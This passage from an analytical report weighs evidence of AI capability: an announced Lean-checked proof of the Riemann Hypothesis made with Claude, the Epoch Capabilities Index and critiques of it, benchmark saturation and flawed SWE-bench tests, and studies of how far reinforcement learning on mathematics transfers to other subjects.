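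*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the code, explains how the rest follows. The chain, combined with much of modern number theory, gives an upper limit on a weighted sum over the primes throughout certain very long stretches of numbers. A zero to the right of Riemann's line would push the sum past this limit somewhere in those stretches, so no such zero exists. A symmetry of the zeta function pairs any zero on the left with one on the right, so there are none on the left either. The last two steps are well understood, and nearly all the difficulty is in establishing the limit.

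Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. A checker can determine whether every step follows, but people still have to check that the final statement is the Riemann Hypothesis. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had already described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, as part of their work on Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools matched Alpöge's theorem to exactly this statement.

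Dozens of people compiled the code. Andrew Sutherland (2026) at MIT reported in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he found no errors in any file and that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so no unproved assumption had been added. Michael Rubinstein (2026) at the University of Waterloo reported the same result in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Both used Anthropic's Claude Code to run the checks, but the results came from the checking programs, and anyone can repeat the checks. The proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are close relatives of the zeta function, but not for the wider families that mathematicians sometimes include under that name.

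The checker itself might be faulty. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) says that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers during 2026, and that people found several in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of them, including Breitner's own, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false result, assuming standard set theory. These checks leave very little doubt that the theorem is true.

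The explanation of the proof is much less complete. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with Claude and two other AI tools, had reached 265 pages by 22 November but still relied on thirteen hypotheses it did not prove outright. Kevin Buzzard, quoted by McBurnett, said "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas themselves. The Clay institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication, at least two more years, and general acceptance before it considers awarding the prize.

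### Problem, method and proof

Proving a conjecture can involve choosing the problem, finding a method and completing the proof. People and models contributed very unevenly to these steps.

| Result | Choosing the problem | Finding the method | Completing the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances | Erdős posed it in 1946 | OpenAI credits its model | OpenAI's model, and later GPT-5.5 Pro |
| Navier–Stokes, forced version | The Clay institute listed the problem and OpenAI took it up | OpenAI credits its agents | OpenAI's agents |
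| Riemann Hypothesis | Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge had dreamed of solving it since his youth | Alpöge and Claude, building on Stepanov and on a result from OpenAI | Mostly Claude, by Alpöge's account |

The table's last row relies on one person's account. Alpöge says he steered Claude by taking two ideas from a simplified setting and finding the right full-scale version of it, after which Claude astonished him dozens of times. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes his timeline, which runs from an OpenAI announcement on 6 October to the finished result on 16 November. But Alpöge has not released his prompts or computing budget, and his announcement did not say which version of Claude he used. Anthropic declined to comment to reporters. Alpöge works for Anthropic, which had gone public the day before he posted the proof, though he says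 a cynical reading of the timing is wrong.

Steven Strogatz, a mathematician at Cornell, compared the pair to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, according to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*. The comparison fits what is public, but it doesn't show how much the mathematician contributed. To find out, researchers would have to give the same model and budget to a less expert mathematician, or run the model without a mathematician. The PNAS study did something close to this for the unit-distance problem, but nobody has reported doing it for the Riemann Hypothesis.

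The case that someone found a new method is fairly strong. In March, well before the proof, Terence Tao told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Claude's choice of √X steps looks like a real contribution to such a connection, but Alpöge had already guided the search to the setting where the question of length came up.

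A rival manuscript makes it harder to judge how far the result was beyond human reach. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has spent almost twelve years working without AI on a proof that takes a completely different route. He released an unfinished draft of more than 900 pages on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Brian Conrad of Stanford, who supervised Masullo's doctorate, calls the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo says it is not fit for submission. If the proof holds up, one person working alone had come close by 2026, and Claude's achievement would be more about speed than about doing something people could not.

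There is almost no evidence about how well models choose research problems. Alpöge praised OpenAI for its "good taste" in mathematics, but that compliment applies to whoever selected the problems, the most famous of which had been on mathematicians' lists for decades. Models do make similar, smaller choices when they select intermediate results to aim for, and a proof of 17 million lines must involve a great many of them. These choices carry less risk, however, because a mathematician can lose a career to a bad research program but only a few days to a bad intermediate goal.

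In a lecture that McBurnett quotes, Tao argues that the new supply of proofs should lead mathematicians to put less emphasis on being first to prove a result and more on digesting it, through exposition, refereeing and the search for its "right proof". His judgement deserves weight, but he had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050, and his view of which tasks will stay with people for long could prove equally cautious.

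### General reasoning or checkable proofs

Aaronson is impatient with people who dismiss these results. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago even sceptical computer scientists would have named AI solving a Millennium problem as a sign that it was time to panic. Now that it has happened, he complains, they deny ever having doubted it and name some other task instead. He was even more shocked in November, explaining in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that he had never expected a lower bound above 2 for matrix multiplication to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP, the central conjecture of computer science.

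His complaint is fair against people who said that models could not do research mathematics, but less so against those who always expected models to master mathematics early because proofs are easy to check.

Mowshowitz quotes a sharper argument from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned of dangerous AI. After earlier successes, one could reasonably suspect that AI was solving whichever famous problems happened to suit it. Yudkowsky argues that this suspicion no longer holds, because the Riemann Hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance. He concludes that the methods should generalize to making AI "very good at anything you can definitely test", including the work of improving AI itself. That claim is very broad, but it covers only tasks with definite tests. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle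 to plan a wedding or produce a podcast, neither of which has such a test.

Checkable proofs suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They also help during use, when the checker can reject a step and the model can try again before building on the mistake. If a model had a 99.9999% chance of writing each line correctly, and its errors were independent, its chance of writing 17 million correct lines in a row would be about 1 in 24 million. With a checker, it only has to get each part right eventually. Analysts' reports have no equivalent checker, and an AI judge can be generous, as experience with the Remote Labor Index showed. By contrast, Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* describes Lean's checker as "formalistic, hyper-literal and remorseless".

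When the Riemann proof appeared, Aaronson noted that nobody had yet needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had not held up. Part of the reliability that makes these results impressive therefore comes from the Lean checker.

The Riemann project also contains an accidental comparison between checkable and uncheckable work. Claude produced a valid formal proof, but when Alpöge asked it to explain the argument in prose, it wrote more than 250,000 pages that he called "slop". The length of the proof doesn't seem to be the reason, because a much shorter one soon followed. On 25 November, five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a Lean proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original. It passed Rubinstein's checks the next day. A program can check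 whether a Lean proof is valid and shorter than another, but not whether a mathematician will find an explanation illuminating. This wasn't a controlled experiment, and nobody has said how much effort went into the prose version, but the result is what one would expect if checking explains much of the success.

Checking can't explain all of it. A proof checker accepts or rejects a step, but it doesn't identify which result to aim for, and it could not have shown Claude that √X was the right length to try. The Tier 4 answers were as easy to check in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5%, as they were in September 2026. Proofs of the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra failed to solve would be no harder to check than proofs of the ones it solved. In both comparisons, the models' ability explains the difference, even if checkable work let developers train that ability faster.

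These results show flexible reasoning, at least within mathematics, where models have succeeded in number theory, geometry, fluid equations and the theory of computation. They are much weaker evidence that models will succeed at work with no reliable check, such as judging the odds of an uncertain event. When someone asked Claude how likely a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was within a 40-day window, it gave a probability of 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated". Human forecasters did little better. Just before the announcement, the community forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035.

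## Statistical studies of many benchmarks together

Models that are good at mathematics are, on the whole, also good at most other things, so their results in mathematics are some evidence of how well they do other work. Even Gregory Lewis, a critic of these statistics, accepts in *General capability* (2026) that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people do on mental tests.

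There are several likely reasons why scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together. Pretraining on more and better text improves a model's predictions about law, chemistry and software at the same time. A new model also often has more pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute than the one it replaces. And language models resemble one another, as human brains do, which Lewis thinks is why a single axis can describe the whole group.

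Benchmark scores can be correlated without a single underlying ability. If a company trained each new model separately on law, chemistry and software, the scores in all three would still rise together. Similarly, children's shoe size and spelling ability are correlated because both increase with age.

### Extracting a common factor

Statisticians start with a table that has one row per model and one column per benchmark. They rescale the columns so that every benchmark counts equally, then look for the weighted sum of the columns that varies most from model to model. This sum is the first principal component. Factor analysis is a close relative that separates out the variation peculiar to each benchmark. The share of variance explained is the fraction of all the variation in the table that the component accounts for. If there are k benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, then

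share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten benchmarks and a correlation of 0.7, the share is 73%.

The share of variance that the common factor explains depends heavily on which models are in the table. Suppose each score is the sum of a model's general ability and a separate skill specific to that benchmark, and each separate skill has a standard deviation of 3. In a table of models from several years, general ability might have a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between any two benchmarks is then 10² / (10² + 3²) = 0.92, and with ten benchmarks the common factor explains 93% of the variance. In a table of only the latest leading models, general ability might have a standard deviation of 2. This narrower range alone lowers the correlation to 0.31 and the share to 38%.

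These numbers are invented, but the effect is general. A single number can summarize the difference between a 2023 model and a 2026 model very well but still be a poor summary of how two 2026 models differ.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

No model has taken every benchmark, and most old benchmarks are too easy for new models, so a simple average of scores would be useless. Epoch AI's ECI gets around this by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

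expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which determines how fast the score changes around 50%, where capability equals difficulty. The formula is the earlier one from the theory of examinations with the slope added.

Two benchmarks in the index, WeirdML and ARC-AGI, have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes, 0.08 and 0.21 respectively. As a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. A steep benchmark is good at separating models of nearly equal ability, but only over a narrow range of ability.

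Real scores from two OpenAI models show how the estimation links different tests. Epoch AI gave GPT-5 nano an ECI of 138.8 and GPT-5 mini an ECI of 142.0, at particular reasoning settings. On an early version of FrontierMath, nano scored 8% and mini 19%. Mini scored 78% on a mock AIME.

Taking the logarithm of the odds turns the formula into a straight line:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

For FrontierMath, the left side is −2.44 for GPT-5 nano and −1.45 for GPT-5 mini. It rises by 0.99 over 3.15 points of ECI, so the slope is about 0.31. It reaches zero, a score of 50%, at an ECI of about 146.6, which is FrontierMath's difficulty. For the mock contest, the left side is 1.27 for GPT-5 mini. If the contest had the same slope as FrontierMath, its difficulty would be about 137.9, and the predicted score for GPT-5 nano, which did not take the contest in this example, would be about 57%.

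The example treats the two ECI values as known, but in practice Epoch AI has to estimate every capability, difficulty and slope at once by finding the values that best fit all the scores. Epoch AI describes this as circular, because capable models are those that do well on difficult benchmarks, and difficult benchmarks are those on which capable models do badly. The circularity is not a problem as long as enough models have been tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks.

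The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places everything else relative to them. Each score comes with a 90% interval, and a model needs at least four benchmark results between 10% and 90% to get a score. Epoch AI's *Overview* gives the number of benchmarks as 41.

### What one number leaves out

GPT-6 Astra's mathematics index of 170 means that its scores on mathematics benchmarks are those expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Its software engineering index is 164, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, even though Astra has the higher general score. This is the pattern we would expect from the invented example above, since the general scores of these leading models are only two points apart.

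The breakdown by field is not very precise, because Epoch AI can calculate a field's index from as few as two benchmarks. Even the general scores of recent record-setting models have 90% intervals about six points wide, so the three-point difference in software could well be noise. The six-point difference between GPT-6 Astra's scores in the two fields is more convincing, and it is consistent with the strength in mathematics described in the previous two sections.

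Even a score for one field can combine gains and losses. On Artificial Analysis's (2026) test of long office assignments, GPT-6 Astra scored about 90 Elo points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, a lead that implies winning about 63% of comparisons. GPT-6 Astra was better at analysis but worse at presentation, where GPT-5.6 Sol still led every model. A user who already had sound analysis and needed good slides would have been better off with GPT-5.6 Sol.

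The same is true of Claude Fable 5.2, which has the highest ECI so far. Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gives it a score of 173.4 in November 2026, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 169.8. Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science, compared with 58.7% for Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5.5, but on ProgramBench it scored 85.6% and Opus 5.5 scored 91.2%. General capability is therefore not the only thing that determines these scores.

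### The trend since 2024

The ECI's main advantage is that it can track progress after individual benchmarks reach their ceilings. Thirteen reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, set a new ECI record on release, from OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The straight line Epoch AI fitted to their scores rises by 14 points a year. A line joining only the first and last of those models rises by about 15.

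The table compares some of these models, and two later ones, with the line.

| Model | Release | ECI | Trend line at that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 154.1 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
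| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 165.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 173.4 | about 168 |

The last two rows are the most informative, because Epoch AI fitted the line without those models. GPT-6 Astra scored within a point of the line, and Fable 5.2 scored about five points above it. That put Fable 5.2 close to the top of the 90% range for the next record, which ran from about 164 to 174 in mid-November. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so scores from different months aren't strictly comparable. One score this high is good evidence against a plateau, but weak evidence of a faster pace.

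The frontier advances unevenly. After Claude Fable 5 in June, no model tracked by Epoch AI set a new record through mid-August, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The two largest models of the autumn then scored above the trend line, so the summer results alone might have wrongly suggested that progress had stalled.

Models without this kind of reasoning improved by only about 6 points a year. The last to set a record among non-reasoning models was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 137.6 in February 2025, five points less than OpenAI's o1 had scored two months earlier. If the index measures such differences fairly, a new way of training and using models more than doubled the pace, and the gains since 2024 would not have come from larger pretraining runs alone. The trend doesn't show how much of the gain came from better training and how much from the extra inference compute that reasoning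 models use.

### Whether a point is always the same size

Lewis objects to the "if" in that last argument. Saying that progress has sped up or slowed down requires an interval scale, on which one unit is the same amount everywhere, as with degrees Celsius. Lewis argues that no measure of AI capability is an interval scale, so the shape of a curve may come from the choice of axis.

Suppose the leading model's ECI is 140, 150, 160 and 170 in four successive years. Here are the same four models on three different axes:

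| Axis | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | 140 | 150 | 160 | 170 | Steady |
| A quantity that doubles every 5 ECI points | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | Accelerating |
| The square root of the points above 130 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 5.5 | 6.3 | Slowing |

All three axes put the models in the same order. The second axis is plausible because Epoch AI noted when it launched the ECI that five ECI points roughly corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete. Lewis regards the ECI's straight line and the time horizon's steep curve as essentially the same trend plotted on different vertical axes.

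Epoch AI says the ECI is linear, so in theory a ten-point jump is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. Lewis replies that the size of a point comes from the logistic formula rather than the data. Under that formula, a rise from 27% to 50% on a benchmark with a slope of 1 is worth one unit, and a rise from 50% to 88% is worth two. Other S-shaped curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would give points different sizes. He accepts that this alone is a minor problem. Replacing every ECI score with the model's rank hardly changes the overall picture, because scores and ranks have a correlation of about 0.97.

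His more serious worry is that people design new benchmarks to separate the models of the day. If progress were slowing but each new benchmark covered a narrower range of ability than the last, models' scores would rise as quickly on the new benchmarks as they did on the old ones, and the index could keep rising in a straight line. The statistical method can detect this only by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from being shifted or stretched. Without that assumption, the data determine only the order of the models, not the distances between them.

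Lewis applies this to the apparent acceleration in 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, along with many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the kinds of work these models do best. He calculates that the newer benchmarks' slopes are on average about 1.5 times as steep as those of benchmarks from before 2024. Part of the jump from 6 to 14 points a year may therefore come from testing the new models on their strengths. He calls this explanation consistent with the data but far from conclusive. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in a set of mathematics benchmarks and in METR's time horizons, but not in WeirdML. Lewis suspects the first two have the same flaw.

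The data are also sparse for such an ambitious method. By Lewis's count, the index rests on about 50 benchmarks and 200 models, most of which have scores on only a minority of the benchmarks. By comparison, a good exam for people may have hundreds of questions and thousands of test takers.

The best reply is to give up some claims about pace but keep the claim that models are still improving. Stretching or squeezing the axis can make steady progress look as if it is slowing or accelerating, but it can't make an improvement disappear. If new models keep outperforming old ones across many different tests, capability is still rising. The line is also useful for prediction even if its units have no deeper meaning, as GPT-6 Astra's score showed.

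This reply settles whether gains are still available. It doesn't show that they are as large as they used to be, or that another 14 points would be worth as much to an employer as the last 14. Showing that would require measuring the work itself.

### Why benchmarks wear out

Benchmark designers have to keep writing new tests because models eventually score near the maximum on the old ones. Akhtar and colleagues looked for the causes of these high scores by comparing 60 text-only benchmarks on 14 properties, such as age, size, language and answer format. They collected the benchmarks from developers' reports and widely cited papers, and 23 researchers recorded the properties.

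To measure saturation, they took the scores of the best model, s1, and the fifth-best, s5, and divided the difference by its standard error to get R. Their saturation index is then

S = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 when the best and fifth-best models have equal scores and falls toward 0 as their scores move apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or higher, which the team counted as saturated. At 0.7, the two models' scores are only about 0.6 standard errors apart.

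The finding that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated depends on an unusual choice. The team replaced the number of questions with its square root when it calculated the standard error. Take a benchmark with 400 questions on which the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best scores 92%. By the team's method, S is 0.86, so the benchmark counts as saturated. With the actual number of questions, S is 0.05, which is far from saturated. Using the actual number would lower S for every benchmark in the study, so the share of saturated benchmarks would probably be well below half.

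The index also measures only how tightly the top models' scores cluster, so a benchmark on which all five models score about 30% could count as saturated, even though the team would call it stagnated.

Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released within the past two years. The difference was not statistically significant, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors when the team analysed all the properties together. Larger benchmarks were less saturated, partly because having more questions reduces the standard error, which lowers the index.

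Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference, which is surprising because secrecy should stop models from memorizing the answers. But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the study could easily have missed a real effect. It also found no meaningful difference between the 28 multiple-choice and 31 open-ended benchmarks, a more reliable comparison because the groups were close in size.

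Benchmarks written or selected by experts resisted saturation better than others of similar age. This is the most encouraging result for test designers, but the groups differed in age overall, and the researchers still list age as a possible explanation. Experts may also have written harder questions, which would delay saturation without making the test better at predicting useful work.

### A false ceiling in SWE-bench Verified

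Two thirds of the benchmarks in the study had documented quality problems, such as wrong answers or test material that had leaked into training data. Faulty questions can make models look as if they have stopped improving when they have not.

SWE-bench Verified gives a model real problems from open-source software projects and runs automatic tests on the code it writes. OpenAI published an audit of the benchmark in February 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the benchmark, and that at least 59.4% of these had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

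Those percentages imply about 82 faulty problems out of 500. A programmer who solved every problem correctly, but not in the way the faulty tests demanded, would fail those 82 and score about 84%. If two models fail all the faulty problems, and the first solves 95% of the other 418 while the second solves 99%, they score 79% and 83%, even though the second makes only a fifth as many real mistakes. A chart of such scores would flatten in the low eighties, and a reader would naturally suppose that AI had reached its limit in programming.

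The ECI can have the same problem because its formula assumes that scores on every benchmark can approach 100%. If the highest achievable score on a benchmark were actually 84% and nobody noticed, the strongest models would look weaker than they are.

The audit also found the opposite error, in which frontier models could sometimes pass a test by remembering the particular solution it expected, because they had seen the problem in training. Akhtar and colleagues cite OpenAI's conclusion that scores increasingly reflected this exposure and not general coding ability. A score above 84% would therefore be as much a reason to suspect exposure as to credit the model's coding ability. OpenAI sells coding models and has an interest in which tests people use to judge them, but Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion and rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

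### When developers train for the test

A correlation across past models shows how scores moved together under the training methods of the time. It may not hold when developers change those methods to raise one of the scores.

Suppose that, over several years, models that scored higher on a coding benchmark also wrote better reports, because each generation had more pretraining and improved at both. The benchmark would be a good predictor of report quality. If a developer now trains a model on thousands of similar coding problems, its score may rise a great deal while its reports stay the same, in which case the correlation seen in earlier models would not apply to it.

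If such training raised a model's score from 50% to 88% on a benchmark with the slope calculated above for FrontierMath, the formula applied to that result alone could overstate the model's gain by about six ECI points, or more than five months of progress at the recent rate. The index combines about forty benchmarks, so a single one can't move it nearly that far, but training aimed at a whole group of them could. Many of the newer benchmarks test mathematics and coding, where automatic checks make reinforcement learning easiest. Training aimed at these could raise the index quickly while performance on hard-to-verify tasks rose slowly.

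Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimize for particular benchmarks, which would lead it to overestimate some models. It sees some evidence that makers of openly available models do this more aggressively. It runs many tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, so that companies can't report only their best results. These precautions guard against selective reporting, but they don't help when a model really earns a high score on a test and is still poor at the work the test used to predict.

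## Controlled experiments on transfer and on better use of the same model

Developers usually change the data, the training method and the amount of compute together from one model to the next, so researchers can't tell from past scores which change caused the improvement. They can find out by changing one factor and holding the rest fixed. Some train a copy of a model on a single subject and test it on other subjects, while others change only how they use the model, without changing its weights. If either approach worked well enough, an employer with a disappointing model would not have to wait for a generally stronger one.

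### Training on mathematics and testing on other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (July 2025), Huan, Li and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base only on mathematics. This is an openly available Chinese model that has about 14 billion weights and had only been pretrained. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding each correct final answer. They trained two others by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples token by token. The examples were solutions to the same problems by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and the team kept only those that reached the right answer.

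The team then ran every copy on four mathematics tests and eight others. The table shows results for ten of the twelve, and the fine-tuned copy it includes is the one trained on solutions with long reasoning.

| Test | Subject | Before training (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 60.4 | 85.0 | 87.8 |
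| GPQA Diamond | Science | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA | Medicine | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| CoQA | Questions in conversation | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO | Common sense | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| HaluEval | Factual accuracy | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

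The copy trained with reinforcement learning improved on all eight tests outside mathematics, while fine-tuning seriously damaged everyday skills such as following instructions. This is evidence of transfer because the copies started from the same weights and were trained only on mathematics.

The size of the transfer is harder to judge. Huan and colleagues measure it with an index:

transfer index = average relative gain on the other tests / average relative gain in mathematics

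For reinforcement learning, the index is about 80% on the four other reasoning tests and 29% on the four that need little reasoning. But relative gains exaggerate improvements from a low starting point. A rise from 10.0% to 28.2% on CoQA counts as a gain of 182%, while a rise from 69.2% to 70.0% on IFEval counts as 1%. CoQA accounts for almost nine tenths of the 29%.

ACPBench has the same effect on the other figure, and its large jump may have little to do with mathematics. All three trained copies finished between 65% and 69%, however they had learned. A model fresh from pretraining has had no practice at answering questions in the form a test expects, so perhaps any training of this kind would have unlocked those points. Without ACPBench, the remaining reasoning tests rose by an average of 9.5 points. Without CoQA, the tests that need little reasoning rose by 4. The mathematics tests rose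 by 26. (The team's printed average for the other reasoning tests after reinforcement learning, 60.0%, doesn't match the four scores, which average 51.0%.)

A copy of the model trained by reinforcement learning on a subject other than mathematics would have been a useful control. If it had improved as much on science and programming, the benefit would have come from learning to answer at length rather than from the mathematics.

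Huan and colleagues also examined more than 20 reasoning models that other teams had released. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not carried their gains into other fields, and the ones trained by reinforcement learning did consistently better than the fine-tuned ones. This is probably because reinforcement learning works from the model's own attempts and so changes the model less. On mathematics tests, the model's internal activity shifted by 8.5 units on the team's measure after reinforcement learning and by about 20 after fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning mostly changed how often the model used connecting words such as "but" and "so", while fine-tuning also changed many words unrelated to the task.

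This is modestly encouraging for the employer. Practice at checkable mathematics can help elsewhere, but the effect is perhaps a third as large on other reasoning and smaller still on everything else. All twelve tests have answers that can be marked right or wrong, so the experiment doesn't show whether the practice helps with reports or plans. The model was also small even for 2025, and larger models may show either more transfer or less.

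### What reinforcement learning adds to the base model

Three months earlier, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Tsinghua University had questioned whether this kind of training creates any ability. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they argue that it makes a model quicker to find solutions it could already produce.

Their measure is pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

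pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves problem A 10% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with trained versions on mathematics, and did the same for programming and problems with images. The trained versions solved more problems when each model had one or a few attempts per problem, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts per problem.

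A base model could reach a right answer by luck, so the team read the reasoning behind its correct answers to the hardest problems. On a 2024 AIME paper, the base model had solved seven problems that it got right less than 5% of the time. One case was ambiguous, but for five of the other six, at least one correct answer came from sound reasoning. Luck therefore explains little of the result. It is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since it's nearly impossible to pass a full set of tests by guessing.

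In a separate run, single-attempt accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the model solved fewer problems when given 256 attempts at each. Training made it favor approaches that usually worked and use rare ones less often.

Distillation, fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model, was an exception. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 solved more problems than its base model, no matter how many attempts each was given. At least at this size, a model could learn new approaches from a stronger one.

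Even so, "bounded by the base model" arguably understates what the training achieves. A solution that turns up once in 200 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt it was. Raising the rate to nine in ten gives that person an ability they did not have before. Yue and colleagues measure what a model could do for a user with unlimited patience and a reliable checker. Such users exist in formal mathematics, but not in most offices. The limit also applies only to training as it stood in early 2025, and the team leaves open whether models given much more of it would overtake the base models.

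In June 2026 Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, offered both an explanation for the limit and a way past it. A common training method has the model attempt each problem several times and gives attempt i an "advantage",

advantage of i = (rᵢ − average r) / (standard deviation of r + ε)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The algorithm makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If every attempt fails, every r equals the average, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With eight attempts at a problem that the model solves 1% of the time, this happens in 92% of cases. The model therefore learns least from the problems just beyond its reach.

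As a remedy, they found those problems by sampling 256 attempts at each, showed the model a teacher's solutions to about 20 of them, and then resumed reinforcement learning. They did this three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. On three mathematics tests, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts was on average 9.8 percentage points higher than for the base models. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it was half a point lower than for the base models.

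This does not quite refute Yue and colleagues, who had already found that learning from a teacher is effective, because the new solutions came from a teacher. It does show that a very small amount of teaching can have a large effect. Cai and colleagues also cite researchers who widened a model's range through longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning.

The dispute matters for frontier models because the company with the best model has no stronger one to copy. It can pay human experts for solutions, or let its own model search for a very long time and keep the solutions that pass a check. If it does neither and the limit holds at that scale, new abilities have to come from a better base model, and reinforcement learning will only make them reliable. Nobody has published this experiment on a frontier model, and results from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are weak evidence of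 what it would show.

### One model, two harnesses

Developers can sometimes get much better results from a model without further training. Huang and Yang, for example, claim to have obtained five olympiad solutions from the public Gemini 2.5 Pro by making it look for gaps in its drafts and repair them. They gave hints on two of the problems, which weakens the claim because choosing an approach is much of the difficulty in an olympiad problem. Without those two, three complete solutions would still have been worth 21 points, well above the model's average of 13 in MathArena's trial.

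A specialised harness raised GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score from 62.7% to 99.9% without any such hints. Changing the harness was enough to gain nearly all of the missing points, though from the lower score alone, a stronger model would have seemed necessary.

The 62.7% could still be right. In these puzzles a model has to keep track of what it has tried over a long series of moves, and a harness can take over part of that job. The lower score measures the model working mostly without that help, while the higher score measures it with a harness that suits it. An employer will get results close to the higher score only if someone has built an equivalent harness for the employer's work. Two scores for one model also don't show how much a weaker model would gain from the same harness.

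Such equipment can lose its value as models improve. In One Useful Thing's *The Dot and the Swarm*, Ethan Mollick admits he expected that people would have to organise groups of AI agents much as managers organise a company, but newer models do it themselves. He had earlier seen elaborate prompts that walked a model through a task lose much of their value once models could plan the steps. If he is right, next year's model will do some of what this year's models can do only with elicitation. Elicitation would still be useful until then, but some of the work put into it would have little lasting benefit.

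### Choosing among models and attempts

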